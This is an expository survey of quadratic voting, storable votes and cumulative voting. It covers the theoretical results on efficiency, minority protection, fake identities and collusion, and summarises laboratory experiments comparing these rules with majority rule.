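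Economists already had a scheme, based on William Vickrey's 1961 work, that reaches the best outcome exactly. But according to Lalley and Weyl, even a very small group can manipulate it, and it requires large and unpredictable payments. Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang independently proposed a scheme related to quadratic voting and tested it in the laboratory. Their theoretical version applies to values normally distributed around zero, and they worked out the equilibrium for two voters.

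The derivation above took p as given, but p depends on how many votes everyone else buys. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, analyse the whole game. Each person knows her own value and the distribution from which all values are independently drawn, but not anyone else's value. They find that p differs between people but is nearly the same for almost everyone, and that the expected loss of welfare shrinks towards zero as the population grows.

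How this happens depends on whether the two sides are balanced. Suppose they are, so the average value is zero, and everyone buys b votes per unit of value. With N voters, the difference between the sides will typically be proportional to b√N, so the chance of a near tie is proportional to 1/(b√N). Since b is also proportional to the chance of a near tie, b² is proportional to 1/√N, and b falls with the fourth root of N. If one town has sixteen times as many voters as another, each voter in the larger town buys half as many votes per unit of value.

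If the average value favours one side, a stranger equilibrium can arise. A comfortable lead would make a tie so unlikely that people would buy almost no votes, and one determined opponent could then buy the result cheaply. In equilibrium, the favoured side therefore buys just enough votes to deter all opponents except "extremists", whose values are so extreme that they would still find it worthwhile to overturn the decision alone. The chance that the population contains an extremist is roughly proportional to 1/N, so the expected loss falls at the same rate. The proof assumes that values have upper and lower limits. It also treats a near tie as producing something between the two outcomes, and extremists appear only when the range of near ties is narrow.

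Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, uses approximations to relax some of these assumptions. He is at least 90 per cent confident in the results he calls claims and about 75 per cent confident in those he calls conjectures. One complication is that voters may not know which side has more support. Each person's own preference is then weak evidence about everyone else's, so supporters of the likely loser expect a closer contest than their opponents do and buy more votes for the same strength of preference.

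When Weyl's results are converted to shares of surplus, quadratic voting achieves at least 90 per cent in all the examples of this kind. In one modelled on California's 2008 referendum on gay marriage, it achieves 92 per cent, while majority rule achieves 6 per cent. When intensities are distributed symmetrically, majority rule achieves the whole surplus and quadratic voting achieves as little as 96 per cent.

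People may also simply misjudge p. Suppose the sides are balanced, the population is large, and people's errors in judging p are unrelated to their values. If s is the standard deviation of their estimates relative to the average estimate, Weyl's formula gives a share of surplus of

1 / √(1 + s²)

With s = 1, the share is about 71 per cent. If values are normally distributed, majority rule achieves about 80 per cent, so quadratic voting loses its advantage once s exceeds roughly three quarters. Ordinary voters, who have little idea how likely a tie is, could plausibly make errors of that size.

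### Equal credits over many decisions

Lalley and Weyl's uniqueness theorem is stated in terms of "voice credits" instead of money. It assumes many decisions, each minor, so a credit that a voter saves for later always has the same value to her. Credits then work like money, and the derivation above applies to each decision separately.

A fixed budget for a limited list of decisions poses a different problem. Credits have no other use, so a voter spends them all, and the cost of a vote is the votes she cannot cast elsewhere on the list. Suppose she has C credits for K decisions and p is the same on all of them. She wants to make

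v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v_K x_K

as large as possible while keeping x₁² + x₂² + … + x_K² equal to C. One more vote on decision k is worth pv_k and takes about 2x_k credits. She gains by moving credits from one decision to another until the value per credit, pv_k / 2x_k, is the same everywhere. Her votes must then be proportional to her values, and spending the whole budget gives

x_k = √C × v_k / √(v₁² + v₂² + … + v_K²)

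The last square root is the Euclidean norm of her values, the length of an arrow with those values as its coordinates. With a budget of one credit, her votes are her values divided by this norm. They don't depend on the chance p, so she doesn't need to estimate it if she believes it is the same for every decision.

In the example of 55 and 45, the values are 3, 2 and 1 for A's members and 1, 2 and 3 for B's, so the norm is √14, or about 3.74, for everyone. With 100 credits each, they vote as follows:

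| Issue | Votes per A member | Votes per B member | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 441 | 120 | A |
| 2 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 294 | 241 | A |
| 3 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 147 | 361 | B |

B wins issue 3 only, which is the best outcome. Each A member gets 5 and each B member gets 3, compared with 6 and 0 under majority rule. If people can cast only whole votes, they can cast 8, 5 and 3 votes, using 98 credits, and the winners are the same.

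If both groups value the issues at 3, 2 and 1, all 100 people cast the same number of votes on each issue and A wins every decision by 55 to 45. A minority that follows its own priorities wins a decision only if its members' values, divided by the norm, exceed the majority's by a factor greater than the ratio of majority to minority members. That ratio is 1.22 for a minority of 45 per cent and 4 for a minority of 20 per cent.

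Dividing by the norm also changes how the rule compares people, so the result can differ from that of giving each person 100 points and adding them up. Suppose one person puts all 100 points on a single decision. Three others oppose her on it, but they care equally about four decisions and put 25 points on each. Her side has 100 points at stake and theirs has 75. Under quadratic voting she casts 10 votes and they cast 5 each, so they win by 15 to 10. A person with many concerns gets more votes in total than a person with one, because each additional vote on the same decision uses more of the budget. Whether this outcome is a mistake depends on the right scale for comparing people.

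### Small minorities and concentrated votes

B's victory on issue 3 depends on A's members following their own priorities. If they knew how B would vote and acted together, each could cast slightly more than 45/55 as many votes as a B member on every issue, and A would win all three. This would use about (45/55)² of each A member's budget, or 67 of 100 credits.

A minority can protect itself by concentrating its votes on a target that the majority cannot predict, as it can under storable votes. Quadratic costs make this harder. If M majority members spread C credits evenly over K decisions, each casts √(C/K) votes on every decision. If m minority members agree on one decision and put everything there, each casts √C votes. They can at least tie only if

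M ≤ m × √K

Under storable votes the condition was M ≤ m × K. The number of decisions that a coordinated minority needs is therefore the square of what it was:

| Minority's share of the group | Decisions needed under storable votes | Decisions needed under quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 16 |
| 10% | 9 | 81 |
| 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

These figures describe the worst case, in which the majority defends every decision equally. A minority can win sooner if the majority spends most of its credits on its own favourites. Still, the rule that stops people from putting too many votes on one decision also limits what a very small group can do with its budget.

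### Close and settled decisions

The derivation's most serious flaw is its assumption that every vote is equally likely to be pivotal. If the chance is p_k on decision k, the best number of votes to cast on it is proportional to p_k × v_k. Suppose an A member thinks that a vote on issue 2 is three times as likely to matter as a vote on either of the others. She should then cast about 4.4, 8.8 and 1.5 votes on issues 1, 2 and 3, putting most of her credits on the issue she ranks second.

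When voters pay with money, this does little harm. As long as they agree about p within each decision, everyone's votes on a settled decision shrink in the same proportion, so the comparison between the two sides stays right. Under a fixed budget, however, people spend the credits they save on a settled decision on the other decisions, and some people save more than others.

Suppose, for example, that A has 70 members and B has 30, with the values in the table above. If all of them vote in proportion to their values, B wins issue 3 by 241 votes to 187. This is the right outcome, since B has 90 at stake on that issue and A has 70. Now suppose a large third group cares only about issue 1 and is certain to decide it. A's members had planned to spend nearly two thirds of their credits on issue 1 and can now use them elsewhere, while B's members had planned to spend very little on it. A now wins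 issue 3 by 313 votes to 250, although nobody's feelings about that issue have changed.

Casella and Sanchez say that casting votes in proportion to intensity of preference is optimal only under simplifying assumptions. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) derives the best way to divide a fixed stake among several proposals, which depends on how the other voters have divided theirs, so a voter who doesn't know this must guess.

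### One election with several options

*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) formally models quadratic voting in which all voters have equal credits. The model covers a single election in which one of several options wins, not a series of separate yes-or-no decisions. Each voter casts a whole number of votes for or against any of the options, and the squares of these numbers may not add up to more than her credits.

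Under quadratic voting, an option can lose even if most voters rank it first. If two people each cast one vote for one option and a third person casts three votes for another, the second option wins by three votes to two. The rule is also consistent, meaning that if several separate electorates all choose the same option, it still wins when their votes are combined. Adding a near copy of an existing option, or an irrelevant one, doesn't change which of the others is ahead, provided the votes for those others stay the same. In practice those votes may change, because a voter with a fixed budget may have to take credits from the existing options to support or oppose the new one.

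Quadratic voting fails a test called "no favourite betrayal". A voter can sometimes do better by giving more votes to another option than to her favourite, for instance when her favourite has no chance of winning. Approval voting, in which people mark every option they find acceptable, and score voting, in which they rate each option on a scale, pass this test. Neither rule makes voters use up a budget to support an option.

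Georgescu and colleagues also show that a computer can efficiently check whether a set of ballots is an equilibrium, meaning that no voter could gain by changing her ballot. For one voter, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of options and with the budget to the power 1.5. However, the calculation requires everyone's preferences as input.

The argument about welfare is less convincing. It is that each person spends less in the money version as the population grows, so even a small budget will eventually be enough and the efficiency results carry over. But people in the money version buy few votes because money has other uses. In the fixed-budget model, unspent credits are worthless, so voters have no reason to leave any unspent. The efficiency proofs for money therefore do not establish that equal credits produce the best outcomes over a list of decisions.

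### Wealth and an equal say

Critics of the money version raise two ethical objections. The first is that votes measure willingness to pay rather than how much a decision matters to someone's life. If a rich person and a poor person have the same amount at stake, the rich person will pay more, because she gives up luxuries while the poor person gives up necessities.

If rich and poor people have the same mix of opinions and intensities, this distortion affects both sides equally and the better side still wins. If they differ, it can change the outcome. Suppose a proposal harms 20 rich people by one unit of well-being each and benefits 80 poor people by u units each, and a dollar is worth four times as much to the poor. The proposal does more good than harm if u is above 1/4. But the poor buy a quarter as many votes per unit of well-being, so under quadratic voting it passes only if u is above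 1. Majority rule always passes it. Majority rule is therefore wrong when u is below 1/4, quadratic voting is wrong when u is between 1/4 and 1, and both correctly pass the proposal when u is above 1.

Buying votes works especially badly for questions about redistribution. If a proposal would move money from one group to another, the losers should be willing to pay as much to stop it as the gainers would to pass it. Willingness to pay therefore doesn't show whether the transfer is fair.

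One remedy would be to charge poorer voters less, in proportion to what a dollar is worth to them. But someone would have to decide what a dollar is worth to each person. That judgement is as much moral as factual, and building it into the voting rule would invite disputes.

The second objection is about legitimacy. People disagree about what is just or beneficial, and the state enforces its decisions on everyone, so citizens should have an equal opportunity to influence them. If votes cost money, that opportunity depends on wealth. In the extreme case, the poor cannot afford any votes, and the rule has the same effect as a law that excludes them. Defenders answer that money already influences politics through donations and lobbying, and that selling votes openly might reduce that influence. Critics reply that a formal advantage for the rich is worse than an informal one, because by adopting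 it a society publicly shows that it does not care about giving everyone an equal say.

Giving everyone equal credits largely answers both objections. People may cast different numbers of votes on a decision, but they all had the same opportunity, and someone who saved her credits for another decision has no grounds for complaint. The critics themselves think this version is promising, and compare it to several people agreeing on how to divide a collection of objects they own in common. They also concede that a persistent minority may not have an equal opportunity under majority rule. Lalley and Weyl accept that using real money may be unjust where wealth is unequal.

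### False identities

Because the first votes cost the fewest credits, a person can gain by pretending to be several people. With 100 credits she can buy 10 votes. If she divides them equally among four accounts, each account's 25 credits buy 5 votes, for a total of 20. As *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) points out, dividing credits equally among n accounts multiplies a person's votes by √n, and Lalley and Weyl's proof assumes that everyone has exactly one account. Online, new accounts cost almost nothing.

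This kind of splitting is possible when people buy votes with money or transferable tokens. If the organiser instead gives every account 100 credits, a cheat with four accounts gets 400 credits and can cast 40 votes. Using n accounts then multiplies the cheat's influence by n, as it would under majority rule or storable votes, so the quadratic cost offers no protection.

The obvious defense against people voting under several identities is to check identities. Weyl adds that fraud in a large electorate would have to be ambitious to succeed. For the money version, he considers an electorate the size of California's in which some voters have very intense preferences. He estimates that an undetected cheat would need one or two dozen identities to do serious harm. If the other voters expected the fraud, they would buy more votes in response, and the cheat would need hundreds of thousands of identities.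 The second estimate does not apply when voters have equal credits, because honest voters cannot increase their total spending and can only move votes from other decisions.

### Collusion

Two real people can achieve the same effect by agreement. A post on the forum LessWrong, *quadratic voting and collusion*, describes two friends who have 100 credits each and care about one cause each, not the same one. If they vote separately, each cause receives 10 votes. If both friends split their credits evenly between the causes, each casts about 7.1 votes per cause, and each cause receives about 14.1. A group of n such friends multiplies the votes for each cause by √n, just like one person with n accounts.

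This agreement would achieve nothing under storable votes, since 50 votes from each friend add up to the same 100. It helps under quadratic voting only because the friends have different priorities. In the example of 55 and 45, the members of each group have identical values, so they would gain nothing by averaging their ballots. A group whose members take the same side but care most about different decisions can gain a lot, and a large majority may well have more varied priorities than a small minority.

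Georgescu and colleagues show that people can often collude without anyone spending more. If one voter casts 8 votes on one option and 2 on another, and a second voter casts 2 and 8, each can move one vote to the option she supports less. The totals stay the same, but each voter spends 58 credits instead of 68. Opponents can also agree to withdraw votes that cancel out. In one example, five people spend 157 credits to cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on an option, for a total of 3. If three of them withdraw and the other two cast 2 votes and 1 vote, the total is still 3, but the group spends only 5 credits.

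Some commenters on the LessWrong post see nothing wrong with this. They argue that groups have always supported each other's causes, and that a rule that rewards cooperation may be a good one. But when a coalition merely exploits the price of votes, without persuading its members to care about each other's causes, the votes no longer indicate how much anyone cares, and people without partners lose influence.

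The usual defence is a ballot so secret that voters cannot prove how they voted, even if they want to. Cryptographic systems can provide this while still proving that the count is correct. With such a ballot, each friend has a reason to break the agreement. If one keeps it and the other secretly puts all 100 credits on her own cause, the cheat's cause gets about 17.1 votes and the loyal friend's cause about 7.1. If both cheat, each cause goes back to 10 votes.

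The post gives two reasons to doubt that this is enough. People often keep promises that nobody can check, and agents that can predict each other's reasoning accurately could cooperate without seeing the ballots. But most people would trust only a few partners this far.

Weyl's estimates for the money version suggest that collusion is a danger when nobody expects it. In a population like California's, three to seven of the most intense voters could do serious damage if they kept their agreement perfectly. Once he allows for members' temptation to cheat on each other, a successful group would need nearly 100 members when one side is ahead. If the public expected collusion and bought more votes in response, the group would need about a thousand. These estimates assume that a few people have very extreme values. If there is a limit to how strongly anyone can feel, even two unexpected colluders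 can do harm when one side is ahead. With equal credits, the public is less able to respond, so a small group voting this way has less protection from collusion than these estimates suggest.

### Unequally informed voters

The analysis so far assumes that people know what they want. When they share a goal and disagree only about how to reach it, the group needs to give more weight to those who know more. In *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance*, Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas show that quadratic voting can then do worse than linear voting, in which each vote costs the same. The rising cost of each extra vote discourages well-informed people from casting as many votes as their knowledge warrants. Someone who ought to have nine times the influence of a person who is guessing must spend 81 times as much to get it.

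Weyl is more optimistic about quadratic voting when voters share a goal. Being able to buy more or fewer votes lets a person indicate how sure she is of her choice, which she can't do with a single vote. Weyl expects quadratic voting to combine information better than majority rule in almost any large population where people's evidence varies in strength, though he has not proved this in general. His view is compatible with the finding above, which compares quadratic voting with votes at a constant price, not with one vote per person. According to Benhaim and his co-authors, the best price depends on how both stakes and information are distributed among the voters.

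## Laboratory experiments

A committee member with a voting budget faces a hard choice, because the best way to use her votes depends on what everyone else will do. Economists have run laboratory experiments to test whether ordinary people make this choice well enough for the rules to work. The experiments use similar methods. Volunteers, mostly students, sit at separate computers and learn how many points they will earn if a proposal goes their way. The points convert into money at the end. Because the experimenter assigns the strength of every preference, she can calculate exactly how well the group could have done.

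### Committees without fixed sides

The simplest case has no permanent minority. In *An experimental study of storable votes* (2006), Casella, Gelman and Palfrey placed 182 students at two Californian universities in committees of two, three or six. Each committee voted on two or three proposals in turn, and each member had one regular vote per proposal plus as many bonus votes as there were proposals. The computer drew a member's value for each proposal at random between −100 and 100 and revealed it only when that proposal came up. After the last proposal, it shuffled everyone into new committees and restored their votes. Nearly every session ran for thirty rounds.

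Casella and colleagues scored the results on a stricter version of the share of surplus. A committee scores zero if it does only as well as it would by tossing a coin whenever its members disagree, so it gets no credit for unanimous decisions. Two people with ordinary votes score zero, since each of their disagreements ends in a tie. In theory, storable votes should raise a two-member committee's score to 37 per cent with two proposals and 53 per cent with three. A committee of six should gain about 5 percentage points over ordinary voting, and a committee of three should gain nothing or lose a little.

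The students' earnings followed this pattern closely. On average, storable votes beat ordinary voting by 38 points in committees of two and by 4 points in committees of six, but fell 3 points short in committees of three. The students captured an average of 93 per cent of the available gain over ordinary voting. Across the thirteen sessions, the scores predicted for equilibrium play account for 97.5 per cent of the variation in the actual scores. That figure slightly overstates the fit, because much of the variation comes from the wide gap between committees of two and larger ones, but the actual scores were also close to the predicted ones in individual sessions.

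The students' choices matched the theory much less well. In a committee of two with two proposals, a member should use both bonus votes on the first proposal if she values it above 50 and save both otherwise, whatever the other member does. Most students instead used none at low values, one at middling values and both at high ones. Nearly all of them cast more votes when they had more at stake. In every session with two proposals, more than half of the students departed from this pattern in fewer than a tenth of their decisions.

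Although splitting the bonus votes is a mistake for an individual, it can help the pair. If both members cast two votes at values between 33 and 66, their expected score is 44 per cent, compared with 37 per cent when each does what is best for herself. Some of the students' errors may therefore have helped their committees.

### Three against two

For *Minorities and Storable Votes*, Casella and colleagues ran an experiment in which two fixed groups disagreed on every proposal. The 167 students voted on two proposals per round, in most sessions with a majority of three against a minority of two. For each of its members, a group had one regular vote per proposal and two bonus votes. The computer drew values between 1 and 100. It also cast all remaining votes on the second proposal, so students decided only how many bonus votes to use on the first. Committees changed after every round, but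 students who began in the minority stayed in it.

In some sessions each member had her own intensity on each proposal. In others all members of a group had the same intensity, and everyone knew this. The sessions with shared intensities took one of three forms: group members voted separately without talking, they voted separately after exchanging messages by computer, or a single student cast all the group's votes.

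| | Separate intensities: predicted | Separate intensities: observed | Shared intensities: predicted | Shared intensities: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions won by the minority | 19% | about 15% | 25% | 20–25% |
| Minority member's earnings as a share of a majority member's | 26% | 16–20% | 38.5% | 33–45% |
| Change in share of surplus compared with majority rule | −4 points | almost −10 points | +7 points | +2 points |

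The last row for separate intensities also includes one session with groups of five and four, in which the minority won about 23 per cent of decisions. Under majority rule the minority would have won no decisions in any session, so the gain in fairness was large. Payoffs were still far from equal, with minority members taking home about $17 on average over a whole session and majority members about $31.

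When the members of a group cared about the same proposals, the minority's victories slightly raised total welfare. When they cared about different proposals, those victories lowered total welfare by more than the theory had predicted. In that case, the minority won only about 15 per cent of decisions, while the best outcome would have given it 22.5 per cent, so the loss must have come from which decisions it won, not how many. A minority whose members have different priorities casts its heaviest votes on proposals that a few of them care a lot about, even though the majority may have more at stake in total.

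These numbers come from eleven sessions, only three of them with separate intensities. The estimated 2-point gain is too small to be strong evidence. The direction of the difference between the two kinds of group is better supported, because the frequency of minority victories, the minority's earnings and total welfare all moved as predicted.

### Hiding votes from the majority

Casella and colleagues also tested the hide-and-seek model of *Democracy for Polarized Committees*, in which every issue is worth the same to everyone. The 135 participants, all students at Columbia University, were assigned to an orange minority or a blue majority. Each distributed four balls among four urns and earned 100 points for every urn in which their colour had more balls. One orange member played against two blue members in some sessions, two against three in others, and two against four in the rest. Each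 session had ten rounds without communication, followed by ten in which members of the same group could chat for two minutes before choosing.

The minority won between 24 and 33 per cent of the urns. Theory predicted 25 per cent in every case except when a minority of two faced a majority of three with chat, where it predicted 33 per cent. Chat made little difference to the results, although the students used it to coordinate how they distributed their balls. Ninety-one per cent of their conversations mentioned a particular distribution, and 84 per cent ended in an explicit agreement.

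Again, many allocations differed from the equilibrium strategy, including at least 40 per cent of those in the rounds without chat. But minority members saw immediately that they had to concentrate their votes, and 41 of the 48 never put balls in more than two urns. Majority members were less sure what to do. Some put balls in all four urns, and others tried to guess which urns the minority would choose. In one round, a member of a blue group of three advised spreading the balls evenly, saying "orange members not smart enough to do 2 urns 4 balls". The two orange members put four balls in each of two urns and won both.

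The minority's success did not depend on the majority playing badly. Casella and colleagues calculated that the minority would still have won between 16 and 28 per cent of the urns if the majority had known how often the minority made each choice and had coordinated perfectly against it. With the roles reversed, the minority would have won between 29 and 43 per cent, so the majority had also protected itself fairly well.

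Because every issue had the same value, this experiment measures fairness but cannot show whether the minority won the issues it cared about most. It also tested only large minorities, the smallest being a third of the committee. In theory, a minority of less than a fifth cannot win any of four issues if the majority spreads its votes evenly.

### Why mistakes cost so little, and who pays for them

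In all of these experiments, people earned roughly what the theory predicted, though they often did not play the strategies it predicted. One reason is that mistakes near a threshold reduce earnings only slightly. In the earlier example, a committee of two votes on two proposals. If the other member plays the equilibrium strategy, a member who moves both bonus votes from one proposal to the other lowers her chance of getting her way on the first by 25 percentage points and raises it on the second by the same amount. If she values today's proposal at 55 and mistakenly saves her votes for the next, which will be worth about 50 to her on average, she loses a quarter of the difference, or just over one point. If she makes the same mistake when she values today's proposal at 95, she loses about eleven.

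Casella and colleagues compared several statistical models of the students' choices in committees of two, three and six. In the model that fit best, people make random errors, but they err less often when an error would lose them more.

In one of the three-against-two sessions, at the University of California, Los Angeles, a single student cast all the votes for each group and so had five or seven options instead of the usual three. Casella and colleagues expected a single decision-maker to make things easier, but a quarter of these students broke the rule of casting more votes at higher values in nearly half of their decisions. With votes no longer reliably reflecting intensity, total earnings in that session fell below what majority rule would have produced. When several students voted separately, their combined votes also broke the rule quite often, but by small amounts, because each student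 roughly followed it.

In the hide-and-seek experiment, all issues had the same value, so strength of preference could not guide members' votes. The minority needed to concentrate its votes and be unpredictable. The result hardly depended on whether a member chose one urn or two, or on how she divided her balls between them.

The mistakes that lower earnings hurt mainly the minority, because the majority has votes to spare. Casella and colleagues calculated how much a member of a committee split three against two loses if she always divides her bonus votes equally between the proposals. With separate intensities, a minority member loses almost 15 per cent of her expected earnings and a majority member almost 4 per cent. With shared intensities, the loss can reach 50 per cent for a minority member but only 8 per cent for a majority member. In nine of the eleven sessions, the minority earned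 less relative to the majority than it would have if everyone had played the equilibrium strategy.

Minority members had more reason to think carefully, and they seem to have done so. Their choices clustered around the correct threshold, while the majority's were scattered. Exchanging messages also helped them more. In the sessions with chat, every minority group nearly always cast more votes when it had more at stake, but only two of the five majority groups did. So voting mistakes can do little harm to the group as a whole and still hurt the minority that the rule is meant to protect. Minority members therefore benefit more than anyone else from advice on how to vote or a chance to confer beforehand.

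### A chair who sets the order

A voting budget might make the order of unrelated proposals matter, which it does not under majority rule. A chair could delay her favourite proposal until the other voters had used their bonus votes, then pass it with her own. Casella (2011), in *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*, studied this danger in theory and in the laboratory.

In her model, a committee of n members votes on T proposals. Each member has one regular vote per proposal and one bonus vote, and knows from the start how much she cares about every proposal. If nobody controls the order, there is an equilibrium in which each member waits for the proposal she cares about most and uses her bonus vote there. This improves on majority rule in a committee with an even number of members, provided that the bonus vote is not too heavy. With an odd number, a gain is guaranteed if a member's top intensity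 is, on average, far enough above her typical intensity. The ratio of the two must exceed

T(n + 1) / (T(n − 1) + 2)

With three members and three proposals, the right-hand side is 12/8, or 1.5. If intensities are uniform between 0 and 1, the highest of three is 0.75 on average and a typical one is 0.5, so the ratio is also 1.5 and the bonus vote does as well as majority rule. With five members, the required ratio falls to about 1.29, so the bonus vote does better than majority rule.

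If the chair announces the order of the proposals before voting begins, the other members cannot be taken by surprise, because each can still save her bonus vote for the proposal she cares about most. The order affects their votes only if they can learn something from it, so nothing changes if they ignore it or the chair chooses it at random. Suppose that a committee of three has two proposals, and everyone expects the chair to put her priority first. The other members then know where she will use her bonus vote, and theirs are less likely to be pivotal on that proposal. If intensities are uniformly distributed, they use their bonus votes on the first proposal only if they care about it at least one and a half times as much as the second. This happens a third of the time instead of half the time, so the chair faces less competition on the proposal she cares about most.

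This advantage is very small. In a committee of three or four with three proposals, the chair can expect to earn at most about 2 per cent more than the other members. The share of surplus changes by at most about half a percentage point, and it rises slightly in a committee of four. Casella could not prove that the effects are always this small, but found no example in which they were large.

In the experiment, 112 students at New York University voted in groups of three or four on three proposals. In some rounds a computer set the order of the proposals, and in others group members took turns setting it as chair. When the computer set the order, students used the bonus vote on something other than their top priority only 8 per cent of the time, and they showed little tendency to hoard it. When a chair set the order, the figure was 10 per cent, or higher when judged against the equilibria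 in which the order conveys information. About 40 per cent of chairs always put their favourite proposal in the same position, usually first, but the other members did not seem to notice.

Having a chair hardly changed payoffs. In groups of four, the bonus vote clearly improved on majority rule with or without a chair, and in groups of three it made almost no difference. The chair's earnings differed from the other students' by less than 1 per cent. These results depended on how students used the bonus vote. If all students had used it on their least important proposal, the share of surplus would have been 12 per cent lower in groups of three and 20 per cent lower in groups of four, well below the share under majority rule.

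The experiment gave the chair very little power. She could not add or drop a proposal, split one in two, or change the order after seeing who had votes left. Casella suspects that the conclusion would hold if the chair also chose the content of the agenda, but did not test this. The committees also had no fixed minority. In a list of questions for later research, Casella and colleagues warned that agenda manipulation might be more serious when there is a fixed minority, because that minority could end up unable to control any outcome.

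### Buying votes with money

Laboratory work on quadratic voting has mostly used the money version. *One Man, One Bid* (Goeree and Zhang, 2016) compared it with majority voting among 250 students in Zurich. In each period, a group of three or eleven chose between two alternatives, and each member was equally likely to prefer either one. Three quarters of the time a member had 10 points at stake (a "moderate"), and otherwise she had 70 (an "extremist"). She gained these points if her side won and lost them if it lost. The bidding rule was quadratic voting with money and refunds, and it let her buy up to ten votes.

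Every group used both rules for twenty periods, and its members then voted on which to keep for another twenty. This unusual design shows which rule people prefer after trying both.

| Group size and price of votes | Share of surplus under majority voting, if nobody errs | Share of surplus observed under bidding | Groups that chose bidding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, high price | 78.6% | 93.0% | 4 of 10 |
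| 11, low price | 71.0% | 84.8% | 9 of 10 |
| 11, high price | 71.2% | 89.1% | 9 of 10 |

The surplus figures are for the groups that chose bidding. Judging by the first twenty periods, these groups were not noticeably better at bidding than the others. Most of the improvement came from cases in which the majority had less at stake than the minority. Majority voting gets all of these cases wrong and so scores minus 100 per cent. Bidding scored 55 per cent when votes were expensive and 43 per cent when they were cheap.

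Participants did not buy votes in proportion to their stakes, although the theory assumes they would. An extremist has seven times as much at stake as a moderate and should have bought five or seven times as many votes, depending on the treatment. In groups of three, moderates bought 1.61 votes on average where theory recommends one, and extremists bought 4.39 where it recommends five. At these averages, one extremist with 70 points at stake would still outvote two moderates with 20 points at stake between them, who would cast 3.22 votes. In groups of eleven, average bids would also have produced almost the best outcome, and much of the remaining loss came from differences in bids among people with the same amount at stake.

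The students also paid more attention to the price of votes than to their chance of deciding the result. That chance is lower in a group of eleven than in a group of three, but students bid about the same in both when the price was the same. Goeree and Zhang could explain the bids fairly well by assuming that people choose with some random error and overestimate their chance of deciding the result.

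Moderates were better off under bidding than under majority voting in all three treatments, while extremists gained only in groups of three. In groups of eleven, extremists did no better than under majority voting when votes were cheap, and worse when votes were expensive. They won more of the decisions that mattered to them but had to pay for their votes, and the refunds passed much of this money to moderates.

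This result does not carry over directly to equal credits. Someone who spends credits loses influence on other decisions instead of money, and gets no refund. The students faced one decision at a time and had no budget to ration, so the experiment cannot show how well people would divide credits over a list of decisions. There was also no systematic minority, since each person's side changed at random from one period to the next. The experiment does support the claim that ordinary people who face a quadratic price will buy more votes when they have more at stake, and that the difference is large enough to change the right decisions.

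The way the price changes with the number of votes bought affects the outcome. Goeree and Zhang contrast their results with earlier experiments on vote markets, in which people could buy each other's votes at an ordinary price. As theory predicted, one buyer took control and the group did worse than under majority rule.

### When some voters know more than others

In all the experiments so far, people knew exactly what a decision was worth to them. *A Study of Quadratic Voting* (Liang, 2021) considers a vote in which a small group has better information than everyone else. A society votes on whether to audit its officials. The audit is valuable if the officials have opportunities to steal and wasteful otherwise. The officials know whether they have such opportunities, but the taxpayers do not.

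Quadratic voting could block a worthwhile audit here and let a useless one go ahead. Suppose that two taxpayers would each gain 25 from an audit if the official can steal and lose 5 if he can't. They think both cases equally likely, so each expects to gain 10 on average. The official knows whether he can steal. If he can, he would lose 24 from an audit, and otherwise he doesn't care. If everyone buys votes in proportion to their expected gain or loss, the official outvotes the taxpayers by 24 to 20 when he can steal, although the audit would gain them 50 in total. When he can't steal, he buys no votes, and the useless audit goes ahead. Under majority rule the audit would always go ahead, and the only cost would be some wasted money when the official can't steal.

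Real taxpayers might realize that their votes are most likely to be pivotal when officials are resisting, which is when an audit is worth having, and so buy more votes than their average gain suggests. Liang's model takes this into account, but in one of its examples the audit still usually fails when it is needed and usually passes when it isn't, which is worse than never holding an audit.

Liang tested the theoretical prediction that majority voting would do better than quadratic voting with money. He recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and formed groups of one official and two taxpayers. Each group used both rules and later chose between them. The two rules were about equally efficient, and six of the nine groups chose majority voting.

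Quadratic voting did better than expected because the officials did not try very hard to block audits. Some bought few votes against an audit that would cost them money, and some even voted for it. The same three people played many rounds together and saw the vote totals after each, so an official may have hoped that restraint now would earn him help later. The result calls for caution because people in small, stable groups may hold back from exploiting what they know, but an organised interest with much more to lose might not. The groups' preference for majority voting is also weak evidence, because only nine groups chose a rule.

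### Getting a minority to vote at all

In the experiments on storable votes, voting took no effort, and a computer even cast any votes left at the end. Real voters have to make some effort, and members of a group that always loses have little reason to do so. A rule that gives them a chance of winning might therefore lead more of them to vote.

*Minorities and Storable Votes* mentions evidence that cumulative voting helps minorities win seats. For example, suppose a majority of 60 people faces a minority of 40 in an election for three seats, and everyone has three votes. If voters can give each candidate only one vote, the majority's three candidates receive 60 votes each and the minority's receive 40 each. If voters can give several votes to one candidate, the minority can give one candidate all 120 of its votes. The majority's 180 votes are too few to give three candidates more than 120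 each, so the minority is sure of a seat if every member votes this way.

The effect on turnout is harder to establish from real elections. Casella, Guo and Jiang (2023) explain in *Minority turnout and representation under cumulative voting. An experiment* that the historical record is promising but also reflects periods of minority activism, which could have raised turnout under any rule. They therefore ran a laboratory experiment with costly voting. In an earlier version, *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation. An experiment* (2021), their theory predicts that cumulative voting will raise the minority's turnout relative to the majority's and increase the minority's share of seats. The experiment strongly supported the theory.

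Storable votes and credits create a similar incentive, but the finding does not establish that they would have the same effect on turnout over a series of decisions. The finding also suggests that experiments in which voting is free may understate what a minority gains, because some of its members would not have voted under majority rule.

### Stakes, stable groups and real preferences

None of these experiments compares storable votes to quadratic voting with equal credits. Each compares one of the two rules to majority rule or something close to it, and the groups and stakes differ between experiments, so the results cannot show which rule protects a minority better.

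The stakes were also small. A student in the orange minority who lost an urn missed out on roughly 50 cents, had no history with the blue group and left after little more than an hour. People who lose a decision about their work or their neighbourhood may try to change the rule, form alliances outside the vote or stop taking part, but participants could do none of this in the software. Small stakes could also bias the results in the other direction, since people may vote more carefully when more depends on the outcome.

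In the storable-votes experiments, no budget had to last for more than four decisions. A session might contain thirty rounds, but everyone started each round with a full stock of votes, so an early mistake could not leave a minority powerless for long. It is therefore unclear how people would manage a budget over hundreds of decisions, where they would have to guess far ahead and might forget or hoard their votes.

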